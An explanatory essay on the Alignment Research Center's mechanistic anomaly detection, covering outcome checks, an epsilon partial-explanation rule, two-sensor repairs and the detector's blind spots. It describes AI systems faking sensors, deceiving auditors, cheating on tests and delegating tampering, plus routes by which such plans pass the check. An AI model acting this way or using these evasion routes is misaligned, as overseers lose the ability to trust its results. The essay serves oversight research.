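In the same comments, Charlie Steiner asked whether the scheme led to a regress. If a second AI has to confirm that the first is reasoning in its usual way, a third might have to confirm the second. Christiano replied that the predictor is already part of the planner, and that there was not supposed to be a second AI. The detector only has to search for explanations and partial explanations. A computer can verify any it finds, so it matters less whether the search program is trustworthy. This reply assumes that ARC can define "explanation" precisely enough for a computer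 to verify one.

Best-of-k selection requires k predictions for every decision, and a larger k makes it more likely that at least one proposed plan would tamper successfully. If a fraction p of proposed plans would do so, the chance of getting at least one in k independent proposals is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at one in 1,000, this is about 1% for k = 10 and 63% for k = 1,000. The detector can start with the plan that the judge rates highest and work down the list until one passes, so it doesn't have to examine every plan.

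Training the predictor probably takes more work. Christiano and colleagues note that a predictor trained only on the actions of a weak AI may not be accurate about very sophisticated plans, so developers may have to retrain it repeatedly on increasingly sophisticated ones. Each round needs data on what such plans lead to, which somebody has to collect by carrying out the plans or simulating them.

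Realistic planners also take shortcuts. They may use a learned policy to suggest promising actions, or a value function, a model that estimates how well things will turn out from a given point. Christiano and colleagues leave these out for simplicity but say that in practice each new learned model would need the same care as the predictor. For example, suppose the planner predicts the footage for the next ten steps and relies on the value function for everything after that. If the tampering happens at step 50, the predicted footage won't show it, and the value function may give the plan a high score because of the tampering. The outcome check would then have to cover the value function too, or the predictor would have to run to the end of the plan.

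### When the policy and predictor are one network

Many AI systems have no separate planner. For example, a language model that learns by trial and error to operate a computer is one large network with no part labeled "predictor". Filan pressed Xu on this. Someone has to either find the part of a trained network that evaluates plans, which looks much like the problem of working out the network's mechanisms, or build the network with that part separate from the start.

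A serious objection to checking only the outcome predictor is that it may first require a map of the network showing where choosing ends and predicting begins. That would remove much of the detector's advantage, which was that noticing a change of mechanism should be easier than fully explaining how the network works. There may not even be a clean boundary, because training does not require the two kinds of calculation to be separate.

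Xu had earlier told Filan that it helps to start by assuming such a division and working out what the detector should do, then deal with the messiness of real networks later. Asked which of the two options applied, Xu said neither. If the policy chooses its action using some prediction of the future, Xu said, a separate evaluation of that action is enough as long as it is as good as the policy's own, and the two "don't have to be literally the same".

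Xu's answer removes the need to find the predictor inside the policy, but it requires showing that the outside predictor can predict as much as the policy can. Xu saw this immediately. On how anyone would know, Xu replied, "I don't know, something, something, ELK", and added that this particular hope did not seem especially plausible. If the outside predictor is weaker, the policy may be able to fake the cameras in a way the predictor would miss.

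### A prediction head on the policy

Developers can bring the predictor and the policy closer together by having the policy's own network supply the prediction. They can attach a head, a small extra output that reads the network's internal layers, and train it to forecast results. In reply to Steiner, Christiano suggested something similar for a model-free agent, one that learns which actions to take without an explicit predictor. The head would answer questions about the possible consequences of the agent's plan, and anomaly detection would help keep its answers honest. Christiano expected this to be much like the planner case but had thought about it less.

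Suppose a small company consists entirely of AIs. The owner wants them to make money without doing anything illegal or underhand, such as setting up extra data centres without approval. A human auditor with AI assistance inspects the company regularly. The developers add a head to the AIs' policy and train it to predict the auditor's verdict. They might want these predictions anyway, as a source of reward for training. They also collect a few cases in which they watched the company closely throughout, so they are sure that nobody tried to fool the auditor.

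In those cases, the head predicts a good verdict because the company did nothing very bad. If the AIs later forge some documents, the head may still predict a good verdict, but now partly because the auditor will not notice the forgery. In the trusted cases, the prediction did not depend much on whether the auditor would notice a forgery, so a detector on the head's output could flag the difference. The owner would then order a deeper audit, which the company could not afford to run every time.

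The deeper audit may not determine whether a flagged activity is harmful if the AIs' work is too complicated for anyone to reconstruct. The trusted set would then have to come from simpler work, and the detector would have to generalize from it to harder cases. The owner might also have to treat every flagged activity as harmful, because no one could show that it was harmless.

In this design, the head serves as both the predictor and the judge, mapping the company's activity directly to a verdict. It takes little extra compute, since most of the calculation already happens inside the policy, and it has access to much of the information in the policy. However, its training data need some variety. If nearly every audit ends well, a head can be accurate by always predicting a pass, and explaining those predictions would give a detector little information.

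Sharing the network could also undermine the purpose of the outcome check, because the head reads the policy's internal activity, which may include its motives. The head could learn to predict a pass because the policy only does what it expects to pass. This is the same explanation as in the full chain, and it covers forgery as well as honest accounting. Developers could make this shortcut less useful by also training the head on actions that the policy did not choose, such as plans written by people or a weaker AI, including some that fail the audit. The head would then have to work out the verdict from the action. Whether this would remove all influence of the motive is an open question.

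### A separately trained predictor

A separate model with its own weights avoids the shared activity. It receives the situation and the action and predicts the measurements. This is the outside evaluation that Xu had in mind, and it fits the formula judge(predictor(s, a)) most literally. Developers can give it actions from any source and use it with several policies.

Training a separate predictor also takes the most work of the options. The policy gains foresight as a by-product of learning to act, while the separate model has to acquire comparable foresight on its own. Further training may also teach the policy new tricks, which the predictor must then learn to account for. As with the planner, the data must include the results of sophisticated plans. The most useful examples are plans that defeat the sensors, and developers have good reason not to try such plans in the real world.

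Christiano's reply to Steiner is also somewhat weaker here, because this setup does include a second AI. That AI doesn't choose actions, which removes one incentive to deceive, but developers still have to be confident that it is trying only to predict. Filan pointed out that a model people call a predictor might be trying to fool them. Xu described the assumption of a benign predictor as the simplest setting to think about, but unrealistic in a variety of cases.

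An explicit planner is therefore the best fit for a developer who can choose the design, provided that the planner's predictor covers the whole plan. If the policy is already built as a single network, the developer can use a prediction head, which shares what the policy has learned but perhaps also its goals, or a separate model, which shares neither. A developer could also use both and look closely at any action on which their forecasts disagree.

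### What leaving out the motive gains

Suppose three policies all propose to play a recording of the diamond over an empty pedestal. One belongs to a well-meaning AI that has misunderstood its instructions, one to a reward-seeker, and one to a schemer that wants the diamond for itself. The expression judge(predictor(s, a)) does not include the policy, and s and a are the same in all three cases. If the predictor is separate from the policy, the detector must therefore give all three the same verdict.

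The objection that an AI may be "always just waiting until you can take over" no longer applies when the detector examines the predictor, because that motive doesn't explain how a recording puts a diamond on the screen. If the predictor represents the recording, the picture has a different source than it did in the trusted cases, whatever the AI's motives in either case.

Checking the outcome predictor also helps with the penalty-avoiding AI that predicted throughout training whether it would be caught. A policy check could not treat that prediction as fixed, because it had often changed what the AI did, but an outcome check doesn't need to. The outcome check needs a trusted set with very few successful fakes, which developers can assemble from actions by people or weak AIs rather than from the suspect AI's own record.

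The drawback is that the owner learns nothing about the AI's character from a plan that passes. A schemer that drops the steel door in front of the robber protects the diamond in the usual way, so its plan should pass an outcome check. An owner who wants to know whether the AI is a schemer needs another method.

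## How the check judges a proposed action

When a plan reaches the outcome check, the predictor and judge have already forecast that its result will look good. The detector has to check whether the usual mechanism is behind that forecast. The appendix to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 post on mechanistic anomaly detection has the detector test each plan against many partial explanations. Comparing the plan with a single complete explanation would not settle the question, because a complete explanation of why diamonds appear on camera would probably include tampering. Even if nobody tampered in any trusted case, the predictor may have given tampering a small probability in some of them.

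### The procedure

The procedure has four steps:

1. Find an explanation of why the predictor so often forecasts a safe-looking diamond on the trusted set.
2. Choose a small number ε (epsilon) that is larger than the share of those forecasts that comes from tampering or other bad causes.
3. Consider every partial explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the forecasts. A partial explanation keeps some of the mechanisms in the full explanation and ignores the rest.
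4. Work out how much of the new plan's good-looking result each of these partial explanations accounts for. The lowest figure is the plan's score.

ARC calls a partial explanation that meets the condition in step 3 "plausibly good". The owner doesn't know which mechanisms are bad, only that together they account for less than ε, so the full set of good mechanisms must be one of the plausibly good explanations. The score is the minimum over all these explanations, so it can't exceed the share of the result that good mechanisms explain. A high score is therefore reassuring, but a harmless plan may also score low because it is unusual.

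In the simplest case the mechanisms never overlap. Suppose mechanism k accounts for a share pₖ of the trusted cases and a share qₖ of the new plan's good-looking result. Then

score = the minimum, over all selections S, of the sum of qₖ for k in S,

where S must satisfy: sum of pₖ for k in S ≥ (1 − ε) × sum of all pₖ.

Christiano warned that real explanations will not divide so neatly, but was optimistic about extending the idea to them. The rule in the Alignment Research Center post flags a plan if some partial explanation fits the trusted set but not the plan. In one of his replies under the post, Christiano states the rule backwards and says it flags a plan if no such explanation exists.

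### A million trusted cases

As an invented example, suppose the diamond looked safe in all of a million trusted cases. In 900,000 of them nobody came, in 99,990 a wall stopped a robber, and in 10 someone tampered with the cameras and the owner didn't notice. The owner sets ε at 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the true rate of tampering. A partial explanation can then leave out at most 100 cases.

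| Mechanisms kept | Trusted cases covered | Enough? | Explains a new wall plan? | Explains new tampering? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody came, wall, tampering | 1,000,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody came, wall | 999,990 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody came, tampering | 900,010 | No | | |
| Wall, tampering | 100,000 | No | | |

Only the top two selections cover enough cases, and a selection with a single mechanism covers too few. If a new plan tampers with the cameras, the selection without tampering explains none of the result, so the plan scores 0 and the detector flags it. If the plan builds a wall, both selections explain the whole result, so the plan scores 1 and passes.

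The detector flags the tampering plan because its mechanism was rare, and it treats a rare good mechanism in the same way. Suppose the AI proposes to set off an alarm that brings the police, which never happened in the trusted cases. No selection contains the alarm, so the plan scores 0. Now suppose the alarm had saved the diamond in 50 of the trusted cases and the wall had saved it in 99,940. A selection that leaves out both the alarm and the tampering still covers 999,940 cases, which is enough, so the alarm plan scores 0 despite those 50 successes. At this value of ε, the detector is only certain to accept a defence that has at least 101 examples in the million trusted cases.

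A smaller ε helps, up to a point. At 1 in 50,000, a selection can leave out only 20 cases, so the alarm passes and the tampering is still rare enough to leave out. At 1 in 200,000, the limit is 5 cases, so every selection must include tampering and the detector passes the fake. If ε were 1 in 10, even the wall would be rare enough to leave out. The owner therefore needs a fairly good upper estimate of how much tampering the trusted set contains, and a badly contaminated set would require an ε so high that few plans would pass.

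A plan's score can also fall between 0 and 1. Suppose the predictor gives a 70% chance that a wall will hold, and a 25% chance that the robber will get through but the cameras will play a recording. The diamond then has a 95% chance of looking safe. The case where the wall holds accounts for 70 of those 95 percentage points, so the score is about 0.74. ARC's rule is to choose plans where the diamond looks safe and the reason is not plausibly abnormal, but the post doesn't give a cut-off for mixed cases. Setting one would depend on how bad it would be to lose the diamond.

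### What counts as one mechanism

These results depend on how the explanation groups the cases. Suppose a partial explanation could include "a wall stops the robber, except on the night of 3 March". It would leave out only one case, so it would easily cover enough of the trusted set, and the detector would flag the wall built on 3 March. Exceptions like this could be used to rule out any plan. Christiano requires that choosing a partial explanation be like picking terms from a sum, and that it not allow cherry-picking of individual cases. In a later comment, Christiano wrote that one of the steps that could fail is limiting the number of partial explanations so that they don't cause false alarms.

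False alarms can occur even without cherry-picking. In Christiano's example, ε is one in a billion, and the regularity depends equally on a billion kinds of object permanence, the tendency of things to stay as they are. Each kind is as rare as the tampering the owner wants to exclude. As a smaller example, suppose the million trusted cases used 10,000 different wall designs, each exactly 100 times. If each design counts as a separate mechanism, the detector can leave out any one of them, so it flags every plan even though none is new.

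Christiano considered false alarms of this kind mild and manageable. One remedy is to use a smaller ε. Another is to have the AI produce a range of plans whose reasons for success are distributed much as they were on the trusted set. An owner could then score the plans as a group, since leaving out any one rare mechanism would affect only a few of them.

Treating all walls as one mechanism would also solve the problem, but a grouping as broad as "the AI did something that made the cameras show a diamond" covers both the wall and the recording. The ε procedure doesn't determine the right level of grouping. That has to come from the definition of an explanation, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was still looking for. Christiano hopes that tampering and a real diamond will always be separable at some level. In a post a month later, ARC estimated about a 20% chance that some formal version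 of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering.

A detector that passes a plan relies on a related assumption. Christiano put it this way: if every small argument that explains the trusted cases also applies to the new one, the model doesn't know that anything strange is happening. Ramana Kumar objected in the comments that this makes the approach unfalsifiable, because it defines what the model knows in terms of explanations. Christiano replied that researchers could refute the claim by finding a model that pursues a complex plan to tamper with sensors even though no small argument of this kind separates the plan from the usual mechanism.

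### Good plans that the detector flags

The more serious false alarms come from plans that are good and new. The 2022 post considers a trusted set in which nobody ever tried to steal the diamond. The AI may understand how to stop a robber, but a clever defence would be as anomalous as a faked picture. Christiano wrote that the method might "work too well" and flag both.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (Matolcsi, 2025), by a former ARC researcher, gives a more extreme example. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to grab the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down, so the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. Matolcsi found it hard to believe that any definition would count the diamond as safe for the usual reason here and still count tampering as unusual. According to Matolcsi, others at ARC agreed that such false alarms would happen but thought only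 outlandish events would cause them, while Matolcsi expected one whenever a robber brought a slightly different drilling machine. Matolcsi also doubted that the disagreement was meaningful, since nobody had an algorithm whose false alarms they could count.

Vaniver, a commenter on the Alignment Research Center post, argued that important cases typically involve acting for unusual reasons. If people want an AI to find a safe cure for a cancer that nobody can treat, the cure can't work "for the normal reason", because there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Vaniver allowed that there might be a normal reason for a patient to look healthy, but was less sure that the idea would extend to something like designing a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its energy. Christiano replied that the patient should appear on camera for the normal reason, but need not stay healthy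 for the normal reason.

For some uses, the owner may be able to tolerate the false alarms. Christiano noted that an AI limited to familiar mechanisms could still do superhuman work and find solutions no human could understand, provided that the usual mechanism produced the camera image. If the aim is only to catch an AI that turns on its developers, the developers can also treat each flag as a reason to investigate. Xu described such a process to Filan, in which the owner starts with a list of the mechanisms in the training set, inspects anything the detector flags, and adds it to the list if it turns out to be harmless.

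Under the ε rule, one inspection would not be enough to add a mechanism. The alarm that brings the police would need about a hundred verified examples, or the owner would have to add it by hand as an exception. Xu thought the process suited a world that changes slowly, where people have time to decide whether something strange is bad. It works much less well in an emergency, and it doesn't help when the plan is too complicated for anyone to inspect.

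### Two sensors and one cause

The proposed repair separates how the diamond came to be safe from how the cameras came to show it. The owner cares how the picture is linked to the diamond, but doesn't need the diamond to be protected in a familiar way. Christiano didn't think the two could be separated with a single sensor. Everything that leads to the sensor's reading, from the robber's decision to stay at home to the light entering the lens, forms one chain, and nothing marks where in the chain the diamond is.

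A second sensor can mark that point. Suppose the vault has a camera and a scale under the pedestal. A wall produces both readings by keeping the diamond in place, while tampering has to produce each reading separately. The owner can therefore look for the earliest point where the causal histories of the two readings meet, and require that the readings agree because of what is at that point.

*Finding gliders in the game of life*, a 2022 post by the Alignment Research Center, applies the same idea in a much simpler setting. It uses the reason for a correlation in a model's output to point to something hidden in the model. The game of life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally across it. The post describes a 100 × 100 grid with sensors at (25, 25) and (75, 75). A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps,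 so it reaches the far sensor 200 steps after the near one. On the trusted set, this delay always comes from a single glider. A detector should flag cases where two separate gliders happen to hit the sensors 200 steps apart.

Xu worked through the vault version with numbers. Suppose the diamond is present in half of the trusted cases, so each sensor is on about half the time. If the sensors were unrelated, both would be on in 25% of cases. In fact both are on in 50%, because one diamond sets off both. The difference is their covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together:

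0.50 − (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.25.

Now suppose each sensor gives a false reading in 1 of every 1,000 cases without a diamond, independently of the other. A million trusted cases include 500,000 without a diamond. The camera falsely shows a diamond in about 500 of these, and the scale falsely indicates one in about 500. Both do so at once in one in a million cases without a diamond, so the expected number among the 500,000 is about 0.5. An explanation that assumes false readings never coincide therefore accounts for practically all of the joint readings, while one that omits the diamond accounts for almost none of them.

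The repaired procedure considers only partial explanations that account for nearly all of the trusted cases in which both sensors are on (Xu suggested 99.9%) and for each sensor's reading separately in the new case. The detector searches these for the one that explains the least of why both sensors are on together, and flags the plan if that amount is low.

The condition about separate readings allows new defences to pass. If a wall is the only reason the diamond is still there, the detector's explanation of the camera's reading has to include the wall, even if the wall never appeared in training.

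### The five levers

Xu tested the repair on the five-lever vault, where building the wall costs three dollars and switching on both sensors directly costs two. No robbers appeared in training, but one is now coming.

| | Levers 1, 2 and 3 ($3) | Levers 4 and 5 ($2) |
|---|---|---|
| Why the camera shows a diamond | The wall stopped the robber, so the diamond is there | Lever 4 switched the camera's reading on |
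| Why the scale shows a diamond | The wall stopped the robber, so the diamond is there | Lever 5 switched the scale's reading on |
| Why both are on together | One diamond sets off both, as in training | Two false readings coincide |
| Original ε rule | Flagged | Flagged |
| Two-sensor rule | Passed | Flagged |

Under the original rule, the AI can't do anything about the robber because both plans are new. With two sensors, the wall plan passes. Explaining either reading requires the wall and the diamond, and because of the training data, every acceptable explanation must also include the fact that a diamond sets off both sensors. The tampering plan fails because each lever explains one reading. The only link between them is a coincidence of false readings, which was so rare in training that an explanation can omit it. A search for the cheapest plan that passes will therefore select the wall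 plan, which costs three dollars and keeps the diamond.

Flipping all five levers would also keep the diamond, and Xu didn't mind if the search found that plan. The rule would probably flag it if applied strictly, because the fourth and fifth levers are enough to explain the two readings without the wall. This false alarm would be harmless, since the plan costs two dollars more than the wall alone.

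Filan was puzzled that the detector seems to look for an explanation in which the camera shows a diamond and the scale shows a diamond, but the two don't both show one. Xu admitted that this "sounds absurd". Logically, if each sensor shows a diamond, both do. But the explanations ARC has in mind are closer to statistical estimates than to proofs. They build up a prediction from separate contributions, such as averages and covariances, and need not include every conclusion that follows from them. An explanation that assumes false readings never coincide fails to account for about one part in a million of the joint readings in training, but all of the joint reading in the tampering case. Xu's test looks for this kind of mismatch.

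Real tampering may be more like one decision that affects both sensors than two coincidences. Christiano's version allows for this with a partial explanation that keeps the links from a tampering robber to the camera and to the scale, but leaves out the robber's contribution to the covariance between the two sensors' readings. Suppose a robber had fooled both sensors together in 10 of the million trusted cases. Those 10 are among about 500,000 joint readings, so an explanation without the robber's contribution still covers more than 99.99% of them. It could not leave out the diamond's contribution and still cover nearly all of them.

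Christiano thought this might work for cumulant propagation, a simple type of explanation that tracks averages, covariances and similar statistics through a model layer by layer. ARC had put the repair mostly on hold until it knew more about how explanations would work. A real system would also have more than two measurements. In Vaniver's cancer cure example, a patient's scans, blood tests and ability to climb stairs normally agree because the patient is well. A new drug could change all of them by making the patient well, but faking them would take a separate trick for each.

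### Asking for better sensors

The repair defines a safe diamond by how particular sensors normally agree, which causes problems when an AI improves the sensors. Filan described people who watch camera feeds to check that humanity is doing well. A helpful AI might cure their illnesses, help them concentrate or make electronics more reliable. Any of these would change how closely the observers' reports agree, and the detector might flag the improvement.

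Xu was unsure how to handle this. The simplest arrangement would leave all sensor upgrades to humans and use the AI only to protect people. People could still ask for useful things that the training data specified, such as a strawberry that appears in front of them for the normal reason. Xu thought people might be able to ask for a better camera with a very clever request, but didn't know how.

The owner could still upgrade the cameras gradually. If the owner adds a sixth camera to the five old ones, the definition of a safe diamond still uses only the five, and the AI ignores the sixth when choosing actions. The owner can then use the old cameras to build a new trusted set that includes the sixth, and run the procedure again. Xu worried about upgrading all the cameras at once, which could leave nobody able to check whether the people on the screen were still alive.

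### Deleting half the plan

Matolcsi calls another form of the repair "the fragility of sensor tampering". If an AI does only half of an honest job, the robber may get the diamond, but the sensors will agree that it is gone. If the AI does only half of a tampering job, one sensor may show a diamond while the other shows an empty pedestal. A detector could therefore remove some actions from a plan and use the predictor to see what the sensors would show.

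The first three levers can be kept or dropped in eight combinations. One combination builds the wall, and both sensors stay on. The other seven let the robber in, and both sensors turn off. The fourth and fifth levers have four combinations, and the sensors disagree in two of them.

Matolcsi called this a clever idea that might be useful in some cases, but it doesn't need a theory of explanations. If plans were in English, a researcher could delete half the sentences, and cruder deletions may work on plans that people can't read. Matolcsi also supported related experiments that add random noise to a model's internal activity to see whether signs of tampering or deception appear. Matolcsi was therefore unsure what ARC's explanations contributed. As far as Matolcsi could tell, nobody had proposed a concrete way to use them for the repair, and ARC had added the idea after realising that the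 original method would flag too many new situations.

Nobody seems to have filled this gap since. In a comment on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still lists as future work the problem of referring to the causes of patterns in observations, not only to the observations.

The number of possible deletions is a smaller obstacle. A plan with 50 actions has 2⁵⁰ subsets, more than a quadrillion, so a detector can't try them all. Matolcsi expected that an efficient search would probably be possible. Random deletion would work well on some plans. If two separate actions each fool one sensor, and the detector removes each action with a probability of one half, it will keep exactly one of the two in half of its attempts. Ten attempts would miss the tampering about one time in a thousand. But if both actions depend on the same 20 preparatory steps, the detector would find a disagreement only when it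 kept all 20 steps and exactly one of the two actions, which would take about two million attempts on average. Plans with long chains of dependent steps therefore need a more selective search.

The ε rule has a similar problem with a similar partial solution. If mechanisms don't overlap and a plan depends on only one, the detector can check whether that mechanism accounts for at most ε of the trusted cases instead of comparing every selection. Nobody knows how much harder the search becomes when thousands of mechanisms interact.

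### Deleting part of an explanation

Matolcsi acknowledged in a footnote that the version based on deleting actions might be a straw man, and that ARC might have a sensible version based on deleting parts of an explanation. But Matolcsi had never understood how that would work. An honest defence of the diamond relies on facts such as "gravity is constant", and Matolcsi had no idea whether the predicted picture would become incoherent if the detector deleted that fact.

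With a camera and a scale, deleting gravity from the explanation might well make the predicted readings incoherent, since the diamond would still appear on camera while the scale showed nothing. The ε rule partly addresses this by letting the detector delete only what hardly mattered in training. Gravity contributes to the scale's reading in every trusted case with a diamond, so an explanation without it would fail to cover the trusted set.

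The trusted set doesn't protect facts that matter only to the new plan. Suppose the wall depends on a new kind of cement. An explanation can omit the cement and still account for the trusted set, but it can't account for every reading in the new case, because without the cement there would be no wall and no diamond. Together, the two conditions seem to protect the facts that an honest plan relies on. This argument is about tidy examples, where the parts of an explanation are clear. In a trained network, "gravity is constant" may not exist as a separate part, and deleting something close to it could have unpredictable effects.

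### When the robber also attacks the sensors

An honest plan can look like tampering if the AI also has to defend the sensors. Suppose a robber intends to steal a diamond and hide the theft by faking the readings from a camera and a scale. The AI plans to lock the door and guard both sensors. The detector tests a version of this plan that keeps only the guard on the scale. In that version, the robber takes the diamond and fakes the camera image, but the scale correctly shows that the pedestal is empty. Because the sensors disagree, the detector flags the original plan, even though it would have protected the diamond and both sensors.

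According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution. The version that deletes parts of an explanation might avoid it, because there is no tampering if the AI carries out the whole plan. The readings then come from a real diamond, and any explanation of them has to include that fact. But if the detector removes the link from "guard" to "camera is safe", and the explanation then includes the attack that the guard would have prevented, the same false alarm returns. This matters in practice because anyone capable of stealing something valuable has a reason to disable the cameras first.

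### Tampering by someone else

An AI could also get others to do the tampering, by hiring people to fake both sensors or building another AI to do it. If the detector deletes that step, nobody touches the sensors and both correctly show the theft. If it keeps that step, the helpers fake both sensors. The sensors agree either way, so a test that deletes the AI's own actions will pass the plan.

Deleting parts of the explanation could help, because it may include separate facts about how the team fakes the camera and how it fakes the scale, and removing one would make the readings disagree. But this requires a predictor that models what the team will do. A predictor might instead infer only that skilled people who want to fool the sensors will succeed. The team's aim would then explain both readings, leaving no separate steps to delete. Filan had raised much the same difficulty about an AI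 that gets whatever it wants. Xu answered that a mechanism has to include how the action affects each sensor, but this is harder to apply when someone else chooses the actions later.

The Alignment Research Center's post on distinguishing mechanisms points out that a planner might delegate tampering even when the sensors are well protected. Building an outside agent that wants to tamper is a fairly simple action, so there is always some chance that the planner will find it. Christiano did not think this was enough to reject an approach, because the outside agent must itself do something deliberate to fool the sensors, and a method that can recognise deliberate tampering by the original AI might extend to the agent. He accepted that researchers would eventually have to deal with such cases, but only after solving the ones without outside agents.

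In the meantime, an owner could closely supervise the AI's actions for signs that it is creating or recruiting agents to tamper with the sensors, as Christiano suggested. This could be practical in the vault, where the AI has little reason to hire anyone. It would be much harder in a company where AIs routinely hire contractors and start other AIs, because the owner would have to work out which of many ordinary instructions would lead someone to interfere with the sensors.

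## Which harmful plans the check catches and which it misses

An outcome check responds to how a plan affects the measurements, so whether it catches a harmful plan depends on where the harm occurs, not on what the AI wanted. Suppose the detector can separate mechanisms as well as ARC hopes, and the predictor is capable and honest, meaning that its forecasts are accurate and its calculation contains whatever they depend on. The AI is a reward-seeker with the same motive in every example, unless the text introduces a schemer.

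A plan passes only if the judge rates its predicted measurements as good and the detector finds that they look good for the usual reason.

| Plan | Predicted measurements | Why they look that way | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play a recording of the diamond, which never happened in the trusted set | Good | The recording | The detector flags it | ARC's central example |
| Play a recording, which happened often in the trusted set | Good | The recording, now part of the usual reason | It passes | Follows from ARC's definition |
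| Carry off the diamond in front of the cameras | Bad | The pedestal is empty | The judge rejects it | Follows from ARC's set-up |
| Flood the street so that no robber can reach the vault | Good | The diamond is there | It passes if the diamond is all that anyone measures | Inference |
| Fit a timer that opens the vault after the forecast ends | Good | The diamond is still there | It passes | Inference |
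| Take over the computer that stores the readings | Depends on what the predictor forecasts | The AI wrote the readings, or the diamond is there | The detector flags it only if the forecast covers the stored readings | ARC describes the danger, the verdict is an inference |

### Tampering that is new

ARC designed the method for the first row. Filan described a larger version to Xu, in which cameras used to show happy people writing notes that they liked what the AI was doing. Now the cameras show humanoid robots that the AI has built, and the AI writes the notes itself. The measurements are as good as before, so an AI that optimizes only for the measurements has no reason to prefer the people. An outcome check should flag the plan because the pictures and notes no longer come from people.

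Xu had already described a more extreme case, in which an AI kills everyone while faking the output of every camera and heartbeat monitor. Even a survivor locked in a box with access to every sensor ever made could not tell that the others were dead, so the evidence has to come from the calculation behind the plan.

*MAD Agenda*, a set of research notes on mechanistic anomaly detection, also targets output that looks good for a bad reason, such as an AI hacking a data centre to put nice numbers in it. Output that looked terrible would give the AI a high loss, which it might want to avoid. This reasoning fits a reward-seeker well. The toy policy switched to tampering only because tampering had the higher predicted reward, and an outcome check examines that prediction.

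When the detector flags a plan, the owner still has to decide what to do. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 post on mechanistic anomaly detection notes that even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe in some high-stakes situations, and *MAD Agenda* raises the same worry about an AI that people rely on for something important. Checking plans in advance makes the decision easier, since the owner can refuse a flagged plan and take the next best one. But if a robber is at the door and the detector flags every plan, an owner who refuses them all loses the diamond.

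### Tampering that is already in the trusted set

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* takes the trusted set as given and defines an anomalous mechanism as one absent from it, so a trick that appears in the trusted set counts as normal. The ε rule lets the detector leave out a rare trick. But once a trick accounts for more than ε of the good-looking results, every acceptable explanation may have to include it, and the AI could then use it again without setting off the detector.

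This is why it matters so much how anyone can know that the clean set is clean, a question Xu raised with Filan. Xu's tentative starting point is a policy with random weights, which is too incoherent to hack all the sensors, so any diamond on camera is real. But Xu added that the owner must at some point have a way of knowing that the more sophisticated policy is not hacking the sensors either.

The random policy is a safe starting point only if tampering is hard to do by accident. In Xu's five-lever vault, accidental tampering is easy. Suppose a robber is coming and a random policy flips each lever with a probability of one half. Of the 32 possible settings, 4 raise the wall and 8 switch both sensors on directly, with one setting in both groups. So 11 settings make the diamond look safe, but in 7 of those, or about 64%, the robber has taken it. If faking the readings instead required 30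 particular switches to be on, a random policy would do it about once in a billion attempts.

The same incoherence limits what the detector can learn from the random policy. In a realistic vault, the policy would almost never build a wall either, so nearly all of its good results would come from nights when nobody tried to steal anything. A competent defence would then look new to the detector. Matolcsi suspected that no training set could be both diverse enough to be useful and free of misbehaviour, because a scheming model may already be doing small subversive things that nobody notices.

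Matolcsi's point is more damaging to a policy check than to an outcome check. If a schemer writes a program that does its job but leaves a weak spot for later, a policy check trained on that case would learn to treat the sabotage as normal. For an outcome check, the case is an ordinary example in the trusted set, because the program passes its tests by working. Only cases with faked measurements contaminate that set.

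The trusted set could still contain many runs with undetected cheating. In the tempting test environment that peralice used, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. If developers built a trusted set from runs like those and missed the cheating, ε would have to be above a third to exclude it, and hardly any honest plan would pass.

Developers can estimate the contamination by auditing a sample. Suppose they have 100,000 programming tasks on which the tests passed, and they examine 1,000 at random and find no cheating. If the rate of cheating were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the developers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%. An ε of 0.3% lets the detector ignore any mechanism with up to 300 examples. To justify an ε of 1 in 10,000, they would have to audit about 30,000 tasks without finding any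 cheating. Even then, the estimate would cover only the kinds of cheating that the auditors can recognise.

If the trusted tasks include one kind of cheating, the detector may still catch other kinds. Suppose the model edited the file containing the tests in 2% of the trusted tasks. If ε is below 2%, the detector has to accept editing that file as a usual way to pass. Breaking into the grading server involves different steps, so a sufficiently detailed explanation would still exclude it. An explanation as broad as "the model made the grader report a pass" would cover both.

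### Plans with a bad forecast

An outcome check, like the detector that Neyman described, tests only results that look good. If the AI plans to carry the diamond past the cameras, the predicted picture shows an empty pedestal and the judge scores it 0. The owner can reject the plan because of that score, without any theory of explanations.

A planner that always takes the highest score would not choose this plan unless every alternative scored just as badly. A schemer with a learned policy might choose it if it believed nobody could stop it any more. The forecast would still reveal the theft, but someone would have to run the forecast before the action and be able to stop the plan. The real cameras would show the theft only once it was under way.

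*MAD Agenda* gives an example that is harder to classify. A model rolls a billion-sided die and kills all humans if it comes up 1. If the policy itself rolls the die, the action it proposes after a 1 is an attack, so an honest forecast looks bad. But the model could instead propose building a machine that will roll the die later. The forecast then gives a 999,999,999 in a billion chance that the outcome looks good, all of it for the usual reason, so the plan passes both tests.

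The judge only scores whether the result looks good, so a plan with a 5% chance of losing the diamond to a robber and a plan with a 5% chance of ending in an open attack on the owner both score 0.95. In both cases, the outcomes that look good are ones where the diamond is on the pedestal, so the detector flags neither plan. The judge would need a scale on which an attack counts as far worse than a lost diamond, so that even a small chance of an attack lowers the score substantially.

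### Harm outside the measured result

The outcome check is meant to ignore anything that doesn't affect the verdict, such as a cat wandering through the vault. For the same reason, it passes a plan that floods the street. The diamond still appears on camera because it is there, and if nobody measures the street, that explanation doesn't include the people who live on it.

The result is less obvious when the AI has to keep the harm out of the measurements. Suppose the AIs running the company build an unauthorised data centre. If the auditor normally reads the invoices for such things, the AIs have to hide the invoices. The auditor's approval then depends on the hiding, which is new, so the detector should flag it. But if the AIs pay from an account that the auditor never looks at, they don't have to hide anything. The auditor approves the books because they are in order, as in the trusted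 cases, so the detector has nothing new to flag.

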